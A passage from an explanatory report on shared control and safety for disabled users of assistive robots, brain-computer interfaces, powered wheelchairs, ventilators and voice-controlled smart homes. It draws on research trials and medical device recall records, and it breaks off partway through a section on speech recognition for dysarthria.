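Most of the improvement came from the filter. Redirection helped the sip-and-puff driver further, perhaps because he had trouble reversing away from obstacles. The youngest driver, however, had slightly more incidents with redirection than with LUCI alone. He rated his performance highest with redirection but expected to use it less often than the other modes. Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected turns disoriented him because he could not see well, and he later preferred a gentler setting.

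Three drivers are too few to show which method is safer in general, and one of the researchers works for LUCI's manufacturer. Researchers also stood ready to stop the chair. Still, the difference between 33 incidents and 4 for one driver is large, and the system that produced it could only slow him down. With assistance, he and the headrest driver both chose to drive up a van ramp, which their caregivers normally do for them.

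### The Washington feeding robot

The University of Washington's feeding robot passes control back and forth between the user and the software, rather than using a blend or a simple filter. This arrangement owes much to Tyler Schrenk, the first of the project's two community researchers. Schrenk, who had quadriplegia, disliked being fed by other people and thought that with a robot "it would be me feeding me". He and the team listed 15 kinds of unplanned event, such as a cough, a dropped bite, a mistaken tap or a failed network. Schrenk pointed out that users could deal with many of these themselves if they had enough control. He died in 2023, a few months before the robot was due to come to his home, and his friend Ko took over.

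According to Nanavati and colleagues, the user has three levels of control:

- While the arm moves by itself, the user supervises and can pause it.
- After a pause, the app offers choices, such as resuming, retrying or going back.
- At any time, the user can take over and steer the arm directly with on-screen buttons.

In the formula, a is 1 while the arm moves by itself and 0 while the user steers, so the user never has to counteract the software's commands. The app runs on the user's own phone, tablet or laptop, and the robot waits for a command from it before each new step unless the user has turned on "auto-continue". A lock symbol appears when the arm will not move without a command. The stop button within the user's reach, the watchdog and the 1-newton force limit near the face, all described earlier, still apply.

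In the first study, Ko and five other people with motor impairments each ate a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room. They could pause the arm and choose what it did next, but could not yet steer it directly. The robot picked up between 65% and 88% of the bites it attempted, depending on the person. After picking up a bite, it stopped where the user could eat it every time for five participants and 94% of the time for the sixth. Five of the six, including Ko, agreed that they had felt confident they would stay safe.

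Researchers nevertheless had to step in at every one of the six meals, often just to move a plate or straighten the fork in the gripper. The stop button featured in three of the meals, with a different result each time:

- At one participant's meal, the arm made an extremely large, unexpected swing. A researcher pressed the button and nothing happened, so a colleague shut down the software.
- At Ko's meal, the next in the series, the arm made a similar swing. Ko pressed the button and the arm stopped immediately.
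- Two meals later, a participant pressed the button by mistake, and the researchers had to restart the code.

Three presses produced one missed stop, one successful stop and one false stop. The team traced the failure to a worn adapter, which they replaced after Ko's meal. The watchdog was supposed to detect a disconnected button, but the arm had kept moving, so the worn adapter must have passed that check. The test click described earlier could also miss an intermittent fault.

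The auto-continue setting caused a different problem. One participant sent the fork back from his mouth, but the software still detected his face and promptly brought the fork forward again. The team fixed this before the next meal. Any automatic step can undo an override unless the software treats the user's last command as an instruction to wait.

At home, Ko could use all three levels during his ten meals. In six meals, the robot brought at least 80% of bites to his mouth by itself, and in five it picked up at least 80% by itself. He steered the arm to help with the rest. Sometimes he moved it to a better starting point and let the software continue, and sometimes he let the software line up the fork and then took over.

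Ko's best-known trick solved the problem of face detection in poor light. Steering the arm to his mouth himself took many separate joint movements, which was mentally tiring. He noticed that he could change the position in which the arm waited between steps, so he chose one from which he could bring the fork straight to his mouth by turning a single joint with one button. This removed the risk that the software would mistake his eye for his mouth, but it relied on his head staying where it was when he set the position. A designer who offers such a shortcut should keep the lowest force limit in place while the user steers.

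Ko fed himself at all ten meals, but a caregiver was due to be present for nine of them, and a researcher monitored the software throughout. Ko was also a co-author who knew the system well. The study is good evidence that adjustable control lets a skilled user save a meal that is going wrong, but it cannot show how safe the robot would be for a new user eating alone.

### When the AI helps to read the brain

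People who steer with brain signals need more help, because the "user command" in the formula is a guess based on those signals. In *Feel Your Reach*, people tracked a moving object with a robotic arm while researchers replaced 33%, then 66%, then 100% of their hand-movement input with movements decoded from EEG. At 100%, the decoded path had a correlation of only 0.24 with the hand's real path, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. Giving such a user a larger share of control would mostly add noise to the arm's movement.

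AI can help by reading the signal more accurately. UCSF Health's *How a Paralyzed Man Moved a Robotic Arm Using a Brain-Computer Interface* reports that a paralysed man at the University of California, San Francisco, could move objects with a robotic arm because the AI accounted for how the brain changes as a person learns. The AI can also guess the user's goal and do part of the task, which raises the question of what happens when it guesses wrong.

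The best-known recent example is an EEG system with an AI "copilot" from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down used it to move a cursor and to place four blocks on a table with a robot arm. The paralysed man finished the block task in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and could not finish it without. He still had the use of his hands, so the experiment does not show how well the system would work for someone with quadriplegia.

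The supplement to *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025) describes a robotic arm that the user steered across a table with brain signals. A camera system found the blocks and the crosses on which they belonged. When the arm came within 2.54 centimetres of a block or cross, the machine's share of control in the formula jumped to 1, and the arm picked up or put down the block by itself.

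Shared control worked better when users could correct mistakes. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* reports that the paralysed man succeeded 93% of the time in the four-block task, where users could pick up a misplaced block and try again. In a shorter task, each trial ended when he placed the first block, even in the wrong spot, or after 40 seconds of steering. He succeeded in 10 of 32 attempts with the copilot and in none of 32 without it. The time limit explains some of the gap between the two tasks, but he also couldn't correct a misplaced block in the shorter one.

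In some early trials, the arm followed a more ambitious rule and acted only on the object that best matched the user's direction of movement. It once picked up the wrong block and twice failed to put a block down on a cross it had reached. Each error delayed the user by 5 to 18 seconds. The researchers also made the arm wait five seconds after each grasp or placement before it could start another, which gives a user time to steer away from an unwanted object.

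When the copilot guesses wrong, the user can still steer away before the arm reaches the circle, or correct the mistake afterwards. Neither is enough when the arm is holding a fork or a hot drink, because an injury such as a burn cannot be undone. The table was also unusually tidy, with neighbouring blocks at least 12 centimetres apart. Two objects less than about 5 centimetres apart, such as a glass and a pill box, would have overlapping circles, and the arm's position alone could not show which one the user wanted.

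A user who shares control with an AI needs a way to interrupt it, preferably through a signal that isn't also used for steering. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (Zou, Gamez and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person with tetraplegia in California used a brain interface to drive a car remotely around a closed test site in Michigan. The participant set speed and steering by moving a cursor. The final version added a separate "click" that braked the car to a full stop. With this version, the participant drove through simulated town traffic as proficiently as people without paralysis.

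Another approach is for the robot to ask before acting. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Dossa and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the user looks at an object to select it, then imagines a movement to choose an action, such as "Place" or "Use", from labels in an augmented-reality display. The user can see what the robot is about to do before committing to it. Eighteen healthy people used the system to drink, open a drawer and operate an oven. But confirming an action at the start does not help if the cup slips halfway to the mouth, so the user still needs a stop signal.

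### Asking a robot to change its behaviour

Language models let people adjust a robot in ordinary words. Yuan, Karachiwalla and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding*, tried this with the commercial Obi robot and 11 older adults, who had a sheet of example commands. Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026), in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, note that the same group's interface, VoicePilot, responded with delays and sometimes did unintended things when a command was ambiguous. Those weaknesses are tolerable when someone is choosing between yogurt and granola, but they would be dangerous if the only way to stop the arm were a sentence that a language model had to interpret.

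In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) give the language model less direct control over the motors. The FEAST robot arm feeds the user, gives them drinks and wipes their mouth. Its skills are behaviour trees, which are fixed diagrams of steps and conditions with adjustable settings. When the user asks for a change, a language model translates the request into an edit to the tree. The model can make only certain kinds of edit, and the software checks each one for safety before the robot uses it. The user can also ask how the robot will behave, and the model generates its answer from the same tree.

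A check that rejects settings outside the permitted range cannot detect a permitted change that the user did not mean. If someone asks the robot to "come closer" and means the plate, but the model moves the fork's stopping point closer to their face, the change may still pass. Before the next bite, the user needs to see the change described in plain words and preferably watch the arm try it at a distance.

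The team designed FEAST with two community researchers, a woman with multiple sclerosis and a man with a neck injury and very little head movement. They first interviewed these two and 19 other people who need help with meals. One interviewee said the robot should not try to feed them while their head was turned to look at something. In January 2025, the two community researchers each ate three meals with the robot at home. The team seldom had to intervene, and both users reported more control over their meals than with a human caregiver.

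FEAST also lets users create their own gestures. During a meal with other people, the man wanted to ask for a bite by opening his mouth, but talking would have constantly triggered the gesture. He changed it so that he had to hold his mouth open for longer. The delay is acceptable because the gesture only starts a movement.

### Letting the robot judge the moment

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) removes the need for a gesture. The user wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which together pick up head movements, chewing and speech. From each second of data, a neural network predicts how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot arm advances if the prediction is below a threshold and otherwise stops. The user sets the threshold on an "assertiveness" scale from 1 to 5, and a cautious setting makes the arm wait until a bite seems imminent.

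The predictions are rough, with an average error of 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for a program that always guessed the average. In recordings from people who controlled the arm themselves, the system's decision to move or stop matched theirs about 70% of the time, even with the best threshold for each person. The system works better than you would expect from these figures because it keeps revising its decision, so the arm can pause halfway if the user starts to talk.

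Fifteen people without impairments, strapped into a wheelchair to limit their movement, compared the WAFFLE feeding system with a robot that fed them every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to open their mouths. Thirteen ranked WAFFLE first overall. When eating alone, participants felt about as much in control with WAFFLE as when they opened their mouths to call the robot, and it took less physical effort. Conversation was harder, and one participant complained that the robot was "smothering me with food when I was hoping to talk".

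The two people who had used FEAST at home then tried WAFFLE there. The man with the neck injury chose the least assertive setting, the woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive, and both felt in control. A single setting for all disabled users would have suited at most one of them.

For the home trial, the researchers changed how the arm behaved near the mouth. In the earlier test, the sensors had stopped the arm when people opened their mouths for the spoon. In the new version, the arm finished the movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. This prevents false stops but may miss necessary ones, since a cough or a turn of the head no longer halts the arm through the worn sensors over that distance. At 12 centimetres a second, the Washington robot's top speed near the mouth, the last 5 centimetres take 0.4 seconds. At 3 centimetres a second they take 1.7, which is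 long enough for a coughing fit to begin. FEAST's other safety features remained active, and they matter most over this distance.

### When the safety system blocks the user

A system that prevents dangerous movements will sometimes block movements the user wants. For example, a filter that keeps a wheelchair away from obstacles can also stop it from pulling up to a desk or bed, or from passing through a narrow doorway. Drivers who can use their hands can then switch to manual control or make the chair try again, but those who cannot reach the switch are stuck.

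After the Washington robot's large swings, the team made its software reject any plan that turned the joints too far. At a later meal, the only route the software could find in time included a large turn, so the arm stayed still until a researcher stopped the code and raised the limit. The same kind of limit blocked the arm at Ko's home, where he got round it by steering to a different starting point. At another meal, the fork came to rest against the plate, and the high force reading cancelled every movement, including the one that would have lifted the fork off the plate. Researchers had to lift the arm by hand.

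The team dealt with the stuck fork by letting the arm raise itself by 1 centimetre after a failed movement. Other limits should likewise block movement towards a hazard but permit movement away from it. LUCI can do this because it has separate zones, so a wall in front need not limit reversing. The escape route also has to suit the user's access method. The sip-and-puff driver in the trial skipped most of the reversing tasks because reversing for any distance with a straw is impractical, so a chair that blocked only forward movement may still have trapped him.

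Loke and colleagues gave drivers one button that temporarily turned off LUCI and another for REACT. One setting for the REACT button switched redirection off for 30 seconds and then restored it automatically, while LUCI's speed limits stayed on. The researchers could connect either button to an external switch that the driver could press. Automatic return is useful for someone who might forget to press again or be unable to, but 30 seconds is long enough for a chair moving at a cautious 0.5 metres per second to travel 15 metres, well past the doorway where the driver needed the override.

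Such an override should be limited, because switching everything off would bring back most of the risk for the driver who had 33 incidents when unassisted. A better override would let the chair move through only the gap where the system had blocked it, at a speed too low to injure anyone, and would keep the protection against drops on. It should require a deliberate action that a spasm is unlikely to produce. It should never share a switch with the stop signal, because a user who confused the two would let the chair move when they wanted to stop it.

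### How much autonomy users want

Several of these projects offer evidence that users want to keep control. Loke and colleagues observe that wheelchair users often prefer shared-control chairs to fully autonomous ones because they want to decide how they move. The WAFFLE team notes that, in earlier studies, more autonomy often reduced people's feeling of control. Ko imagined his reaction to a robot that kept repeating a failed movement: "Oh, stop. Just give me regular control."

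But control is also hard work. Ko clicks by sucking air through his mouth joystick, which could make him choke if he did it while chewing. To send the fork away after a bite, he had to move his head around it to reach the joystick. Another participant had to pull herself sideways on her armrest to reach the top of her phone with a stylus. Fischer-Janzen et al. note that someone who steers a robot arm with their eyes has to control three dimensions with a two-dimensional movement, and that letting the robot do more can reduce the workload and the concentration required. In the wheelchair trial, two of the drivers made fewer separate steering movements with assistance in most kinds of task.

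These findings conflict less than they seem to because they concern different decisions. Ko wanted to steer the fork himself when he did not trust the software near his eyes. When the researchers discussed letting him adjust the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he replied, "Totally automate that." Both preferences were reasonable. A mistake as the fork approached his face could injure him, and his own judgment of its path was more reliable than the camera. Editing the map was tedious, and he had no special knowledge to add. Designers should ask users about each step of a task separately, since a single preference for "more" or "less" autonomy hides these differences.

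Only a handful of people are quoted here, and most of them helped design the systems they were judging. Their answers may also change over a day. Participants in the FEAST interviews said that how they want to control the robot depends on how much energy they have. A setting that suits a user at breakfast may be exhausting by dinner, so users need to be able to change it in the middle of a meal.

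That flexibility is risky because people will tend to hand more control to the machine when they are tired, which is when they are slowest to notice a mistake and least able to give a stop signal. A robot that does more of the work in the evening should therefore move more slowly near the body and check that the user's stop signal still works before it begins.

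## What device recalls show about loss of control

A machine may keep going after a user gives a clear stop signal if the equipment that carries the signal is faulty. Trials of research robots are too small to show how this happens in everyday life. Recalls of medical devices are better evidence, because manufacturers have sold tens of thousands of wheelchair controls, ventilators and similar products that disabled people use every day.

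Most of the recalled devices do not use AI. The best-documented case involves the SmartDrive, a motor that gives extra power to people who push their own wheelchairs. It shows how a stop control fails in ordinary use and what a manufacturer asks people to do while they wait for a repair. Because SmartDrive users generally have some hand function, the case cannot directly show what would happen to someone like Ko.

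### How a recall works

A recall, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the word, can involve returning a device, updating its software, replacing a part or issuing new instructions. The manufacturer usually acts first. The FDA then opens a public record and classifies the action as a recall if it finds a violation, according to the notes in the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Smart Drive MX2 SpeedControl Dial* (2025).

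A recall's class depends on how much harm the product could do, so a recall can be Class I before the product has hurt anyone. In a Class I recall, the most serious kind, there is a reasonable probability that using the product will cause serious injury or death. The recall-tracking website RecallCheck, in *Atalante X, Powered Exoskeleton*, summarises Class II as covering harm that is temporary or medically reversible.

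Faults can come to light when users complain to the manufacturer, engineers find damaged parts during servicing, or developers notice errors while working on a new version. US law requires healthcare facilities to report serious injuries and deaths involving devices, while patients may report them voluntarily through the FDA's MedWatch programme, according to RecallCheck's *Astral 100 and Astral 150 ventilators*. Manufacturers must also report serious injuries once they learn of them. A hospital would therefore have to report an accident in which a wheelchair goes out of control and breaks someone's leg, but if it happened in the person's home, nobody would have to report it until the manufacturer heard about it.

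### The SmartDrive dial

The SmartDrive MX2+ attaches to a manual wheelchair and adds power when the user pushes the wheels. Its maker, Max Mobility, belongs to the wheelchair company Permobil. In April 2022 Max Mobility introduced the SpeedControl Dial, a wired knob on the wheelchair's frame. Turning the dial forward starts the motor and sets its speed. Turning it back to zero or pressing its face should stop the motor.

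In August 2023 Max Mobility began shipping SmartDrive speed control dials with a changed circuit board. *Max Mobility / Permobil Issues Nationwide Recall of SmartDrive Speed Control Dial* lists four faults the change could cause. The motor could keep driving after the user had turned the dial to zero, start by itself while the dial was at zero, lose power, or fail to start. By 12 December 2024 the company had received 646 complaints and reports of three serious injuries: a broken hip, a broken shin bone and a broken ankle. It emailed customers on 20 December. The FDA gave the cause as "component change control", which refers to the checks a manufacturer makes when it alters a part.

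The FDA put the recall in Class I. Its *Power Assist Device Recall* of 3 March 2025 told users to stop using the dial and switch to another control. If the motor kept driving or started by itself before a corrected dial arrived, it told them to press the face of the dial. That was reasonable advice for the circuit board fault, because the company had reported that turning the dial to zero might not work but had not reported any problem with pressing it.

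On 4 April 2025, Max Mobility announced that it might have mixed faulty dials with redesigned ones and shipped them after the December notice (Max Mobility/Permobil, *Max Mobility / Permobil Expands Nationwide Recall of SmartDrive Speed Control Dial*, 2025). A customer who had followed the company's instructions could therefore have received a replacement with the same fault. The expanded recall covered all dials made and distributed from 17 August 2023 to 10 March 2025.

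Permobil's *Urgent Medical Device Recall* reports that the company found a different fault while investigating a new complaint during this recall. If the electrical connection between the dial and the motor cut in and out, the motor might start by itself or fail to stop fully when the user pressed the dial. Every dial since April 2022 had this weakness, including the redesigned replacements. On 12 August 2025 the company withdrew all of them, and the FDA's *Recall Alert* told users to stop using the dial.

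In March the FDA told users to press the dial if the motor kept running, but in August it warned that pressing might not stop it. Turning and pressing both relied on the same dial and cable, so they were not independent ways to stop the motor. The connection fault could leave the motor running, when a broken connection should stop it.

As a remedy, Permobil offered a free wired button called the SwitchControl, which customers could order with a socket for a larger button. It also suggested controlling the motor from an Apple or Samsung watch. In its letter to European customers, *SpeedControl Dial utilized with SmartDrive MX2+ Power Assist Device* (2025), Permobil told them to use an alternative control "if you have one". It could ship the buttons only once it had stock, so a customer with no other control had to manage without the motor in the meantime. For someone who can push a wheelchair,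 that means shorter trips and harder hills. A person who drives a powered chair with their chin could not move the chair at all if they received the same instruction about their only control.

In May 2023, Permobil recalled the PushTracker, a watch that controls the SmartDrive power-assist motor. If the watch was running too many programs, its SmartDrive app could crash, and the motor would then keep running even when the user tapped to stop it. Permobil found the problem during its own development work. Its *PushTracker E2 & E3 utilized with SmartDrive MX2+ Power Assist Device* (2023) advised people to switch to another control, such as the SpeedControl Dial, until they had updated the software. A watchdog in the motor could have prevented the hazard. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall SmartDrive MX2 component PushTracker E3* (2023) lists the recall as Class II, with 6,196 units of one PushTracker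 model affected.

The wheelchair users' magazine New Mobility counted four recalls of SmartDrive controls between May 2023 and August 2025. *Permobil Pulls SmartDrive SpeedControl Dial Over Safety Concerns* (New Mobility, 2025) quotes a customer who had bought the dial to replace the watch and was now "honestly fed up". A Permobil vice president told the magazine that the company was introducing more rigorous testing, and pointed out that none of the recalls concerned the motor unit. That distinction matters to an engineer but does not help a user whose motor will not stop.

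### How many people the dial injured

The official notices give different injury counts, which is confusing until one separates the two faults:

| Date of count or notice | Fault | Complaints | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2024 | Circuit board | 646 | 3 serious |
| 3 March 2025 | Circuit board | Not given | 13, of unstated severity |
| 27 March 2025 | Circuit board | 781 | 5 serious |
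| Late July 2025 | Connection | 54 | 2 serious |

The 13 injuries in the FDA's March notice probably include minor ones, such as cuts and bruises. The two serious injuries added between December and late March were broken ribs and a concussion. In August the company counted the connection fault separately, so its figure of two serious injuries is not a drop from the earlier five. *Max Mobility / Permobil Announces Worldwide Expanded Recall and Removal* gives both sets of figures. The dial was associated with seven serious injuries if the two sets don't overlap, or five if the earlier five already included the two connection injuries. The notices report no deaths.

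The August recall covered at least 33,802 dials. The FDA recorded 25,389 under one part number and 8,413 under another, which Permobil used for dials shipped after the first recall had begun. A third part number adds to the total. People who can push a wheelchair can usually grip its wheels to slow it down, but the faulty dials were still associated with broken bones. Someone who could not grip the wheels would have had one fewer way to limit the harm.

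### Advice the user has to carry out

Until a fault is repaired, users depend on interim advice. One way to test that advice is to ask whether the user could follow each instruction alone, through their own access method, before the fault hurts them. A user without hand movement could not press the SmartDrive dial or tap a watch, but might be able to press an external switch in time if someone had already mounted it within their reach.

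Other recalls involve controls for people with less movement than most SmartDrive users. The Belgian company mo-Vis makes joysticks for powered wheelchair users who need an alternative to the standard one. When the chair switches on, the software should check that the joystick is in neutral before letting the motors run. In some versions, small differences in the timing of software tasks could make it skip that check, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Micro Joystick Rnet* (2025). The chair could then drive off as soon as it was switched on if something was pushing the joystick off centre. The FDA attributed the fault to the design but did not explain how mo-Vis had found it.

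This was also a Class I recall, with one reported injury. The FDA's *Electrical Wheelchair Component Correction* reports that in July 2025 mo-Vis told customers to have the software updated at the joystick's next annual maintenance. A person without hand movement can follow that advice because a technician can do the work, but they might have to drive a faulty chair for most of a year first. The FDA's list of actions includes no interim precaution, such as checking that nothing is touching the joystick before switching on. Even that check could be difficult for a user whose chin or weak hand normally rests against the joystick.

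The munevo DRIVE lets people steer a powered wheelchair by moving their head while wearing smart glasses. In June 2026, its German maker warned that the software could lose its calibration, causing the chair to drift off its intended path. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall munevo DRIVE* (2026) covers 19 units. It lists collisions and tipping as possible results and gives the cause as a change in the software's design. It includes no injury count and no account of how the company discovered the problem.

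Munevo released a software update two days before it sent the warning. Until customers had installed the update, Munevo told them not to recalibrate the neutral position in the administrator's menu, an instruction that anyone can follow, whatever their physical ability. The warning also included "manual override steps", which the FDA does not describe. If those steps require hands, a driver who chose the glasses because they cannot use a joystick would need a companion close enough to carry them out.

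A researcher found a security weakness that might let an outsider control certain WHILL powered wheelchairs over Bluetooth. *FDA recall Z-1827-2026* lists the recall of one of these models, the Model F, as Class I and dates it from 29 December 2025. When WHILL wrote to customers on 23 March 2026, it had received no reports of attacks or injuries, but it warned that an attacker could move an occupied chair near stairs or on a road.

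To protect themselves, customers had to install an app on a phone, connect it to the chair and run an update that could take 20 minutes. According to WHILL's *Voluntary Safety Notice* (2026), the password for the Model C2 was on a label under the seat cushion. A person who cannot get out of the chair unaided would need help to read it while seated in the chair. The update also switched off Bluetooth, which disabled remote driving from a phone until the FDA approved a permanent fix. Someone who used remote driving to bring a parked chair to the bedside would have had to choose between keeping that feature and installing the update.

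### Advice that needs another person

Some devices can endanger people by stopping. Resmed's Astral ventilators support the breathing of people at home and in hospital. A supercapacitor inside them can leak and damage the circuit board, which can put the ventilator into what Resmed calls a "fail-safe state". The machine then sounds its loudest alarm and stops ventilating. No one can restart it, so a person who cannot breathe without it needs another means of ventilation immediately.

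The FDA put this recall in Class I in July 2026. The FDA's *Ventilator Correction* advised patients to keep using their ventilators and to have a backup ready, such as a second ventilator or a manual resuscitator, which a helper squeezes by hand. It also advised that trained people continuously monitor ventilator-dependent patients. A person who cannot move their hands can keep using the ventilator but cannot switch to the backup alone.

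The MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, told clinicians in its *National Patient Safety Alert* (2026) to give priority to several groups, including people who cannot remove the ventilator or call for help themselves. It also advised that a carer be present at all times for anyone who could not respond to a ventilator failure. This is the clearest interim advice in any of these recalls for people who cannot physically intervene, but following it is very expensive because constant care requires several people working in shifts.

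The advice may apply for a long time. Replacement circuit boards are scarce, so Resmed planned to inspect the highest-risk patients' ventilators at a service within the next 12 months and replace the board if it found a leak, according to its *Astral 100/150* (2026). The FDA counted five serious injuries by 23 June 2026, while Resmed counted five adverse events two days later and classed only one as serious. These were probably the same five events under different definitions. All five patients recovered after someone intervened.

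Resmed estimated from its investigation, reports and service data that the fault affects 0.1% of the ventilators, and the MHRA gives the same figure over a service life of eight years. If the ventilators ran continuously, this would be about one failure in 70 million hours, or about one-seventh of the maximum rate allowed for performance level e. The comparison is only a rough guide because it covers one cause of failure and relies on the failures Resmed knew about. But it shows that even a very reliable machine can need a person nearby if its failure could kill someone within minutes.

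The alarm is not always reliable either. In September 2023 ResMed had recalled 55,279 Astral ventilators because of a different supercapacitor problem. The supercapacitor that powered the alarm for a total power failure could degrade, so that the alarm sounded for less than two minutes or not at all, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0111-2024 Class I Ongoing*. A carer asleep in the next room might not wake in time.

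The Atalante X is a powered exoskeleton that patients use for walking exercises in rehabilitation centres. In April 2025 its French maker, Wandercraft, warned that the exoskeleton could lose its balance sideways and let the patient fall. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Atalante X* (2025) covers three units in Pennsylvania and New York and includes neither an injury count nor an explanation of how Wandercraft found the problem. Certified operators were to keep at least one hand on the exoskeleton's handles throughout each session until Wandercraft had provided more training.

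The advice works in a clinic because the wearer does not have to do anything, but at home it would require a trained operator for every walk. The FDA gave the cause as "use error", which makes sense only if the operator's grip is one of the protections against a fall. A company that sold a similar exoskeleton to people who live alone could not count on that grip, so the same loss of balance would be a fault in the machine.

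### What these faults have in common

In several of these cases, the safety feature relied on the same part that failed. The SmartDrive user pressed the same dial that had failed to stop the motor. The ventilator's power-failure alarm relied on a component that could wear out unnoticed until the power failed. On the Washington feeding robot, a worn adapter kept the stop button from working without triggering the watchdog. Engineers should therefore test stop controls with loose connections, a nearly empty battery and frozen software, because a new button on a fully charged machine will nearly always work.

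Changes to a working product are another recurring cause. The first SmartDrive fault followed a change to a circuit board, and the munevo fault followed a change to the software. None of these recalls concerns an AI model, but the same caution applies when a developer replaces the model that finds a user's face, even if the robot's arm and stop button stay the same. The developer would need to repeat the safety tests for that user's lighting, posture and access method before the new model controls the fork.

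Interim advice often gives users more to do when their equipment is least reliable, but it doesn't have to. When Permobil found that software in some M3 powered wheelchairs did not limit their speed with the seat raised, which could tip the chair over, it sent a correction remotely. Users mainly had to avoid driving during the update, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Permobil M3 Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026). Where possible, the dealer kept the chair until the update had finished. A person without hand movement could follow that advice, but they would need to know in advance when the chair would be unavailable.

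Remote updates cannot replace a broken dial or a leaking component. For those faults, the manufacturer needs to know which access method each customer uses and, unless the danger is too great to wait, deliver a suitable replacement before telling them to stop using the old control. If it cannot do that, the notice should state which steps need another person, as the MHRA's alert does.

### What recall data leave out

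Recall records can appear long after users have heard about a fault. Permobil emailed customers about the M3 wheelchair in March 2024, but the FDA did not post its record until July 2026, with a note that the recall had been "reported retroactively". There was also a delay for 715 M5 wheelchairs whose software could let them drive in conditions where it should have stopped them. Permobil told customers in June 2025, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall MS Corpus Power Wheelchair* (2026) followed 13 months later. Anyone who searched the database in between would have found no record of these problems.

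BMC, a Chinese maker of breathing devices, corrected the software in 20,160 devices at a US warehouse in late 2024 and reported the recall only afterwards. It did not tell customers about the correction, according to the trade publication Respiratory Therapy, and later found that up to 196 devices might have missed the update.

Injury counts can also change, and they do not prove that a device caused the harm. Philips said its investigation of the reported harm involving its ventilators could not conclusively establish the cause (Becker's Hospital Review, *After 65 reported deaths, Philips edits ventilator instructions*). In July 2024, the FDA corrected the numbers of injuries and deaths for the ventilator recall after further evaluation (FDA, *Continuous Ventilator Correction*, 2024).

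Low report counts are hardest to interpret for new kinds of machine. The FDA's *TPLC*, a summary of each device's regulatory history, lists 17 reports about powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Seven identified no problem with the device or its use, although the 17 included several broken bones. The summary does not give how many people used an exoskeleton or for how long, so the low count could mean that the devices are safe, that they are rarely used or that users did not report their accidents. Even a few reports can reveal a fault. ReWalk Robotics warned owners of its exoskeletons about battery fires after two complaints, according to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021).

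People who cannot override a machine may also be less likely to report a problem with it. They may need help filling in a form, possibly from the caregiver who was present when the problem occurred. If the caregiver stopped the machine in time, there may be no injury to report, even though the user's own stop signal failed.

Calculating a failure rate from complaints requires knowing how many hours the devices were used. Suppose 30,000 SmartDrive dials had been in use for an average of one year each. If people used them for one hour a day, the 54 complaints about the connection fault would mean about five per million hours, which is within performance level b, a mediocre result. At five hours a day, the rate would be just under one per million hours, which is within level d, a fairly good result. If only one affected user in ten complained, the true rate would be ten times higher in either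 case.

A recall also requires a fault in the product. Suppose a therapist mounts a stop switch beside someone's cheek, and a year later the person's neck is too weak for them to press it. The switch still works as intended, so there is nothing to recall, and the missed stop would not appear in these records unless someone reported an injury.

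## Smart homes that a user cannot work by hand

A smart home can fail its resident even when none of its devices has a fault that would lead to a recall. A spoken command usually passes through several companies' equipment before a device in the house responds, and it can fail at any point along the way. Most people can then turn the handle or flip the switch themselves, but a resident who cannot do that has to wait until the system recovers or someone arrives.

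Amazon describes a customer in Washington state with a spinal cord injury who uses its voice assistant, Alexa, to open and close the doors of his house, control the lights and run the vacuum cleaner. He would otherwise need help with many of these tasks. He has put an Alexa device on his wheelchair so he can give commands wherever he goes.

### From a command to a moving bolt

Suppose a resident in bed wants to let a caregiver in and says "unlock the front door". With Alexa, the microphone streams the request to Amazon's servers until the user stops speaking, and the servers process it and send back a response, as *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) explains. In a typical installation, the whole sequence has eight steps:

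1. A microphone near the bed picks up the words.
2. The smart speaker sends the recording over the home's broadband to a cloud service.
3. A speech recogniser turns the recording into text.
4. Another program works out which device and which action the text refers to.
5. The cloud service sends the command back to the house, often through the lock maker's own servers.
6. A hub or router passes it to the lock by radio.
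7. A motor draws back the bolt.
8. A sensor reports the bolt's position, and the speaker plays a confirmation.

If each step worked 99% of the time and failures were independent, about one command in 13 would fail. Many of these failures would last seconds, and repeating the command would fix them, but others could last for hours.

| Link | What can fail | What a resident who cannot reach the device is left with |
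|---|---|---|
| Access method | A hoarse voice, a distant microphone, a flat tablet battery | Another access method, if someone has set one up |
| Recogniser | A misheard or ignored command | Repeating it, or using a switch |
| Internet or cloud service | No response to any command | Only the devices that work locally |
| Hub or radio | One or more devices go offline | A wired switch, if there is one |
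| Actuator (the motor that does the work) | A jammed bolt, a worn motor | Another person |
| Feedback | A confirmation that is wrong | A camera, or someone at the door |

Some smart home systems confirm only that they have sent a command, and a door's bolt can slide out while the door is ajar. Someone who can walk to the door will notice, but a resident in bed needs the system to check sensors on both the bolt and the door frame before it confirms that the door is locked.

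### Recognising impaired speech

Dysarthria is a speech disorder in which nerve damage weakens or disturbs the muscles used for speaking. Cerebral palsy, ALS, Parkinson's disease and strokes can all cause it, so many people who would benefit from voice control have speech that software recognises poorly.

*Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech* (Alsayegh and Masood, 2025) tested eight commercial speech recognisers on recordings of eight people with dysarthria. It measured word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. Good recognisers score below 5% on typical speech. The leading systems scored about 1 to 2% for the two speakers with mild dysarthria, but every system scored above 51% for the four with severe dysarthria.

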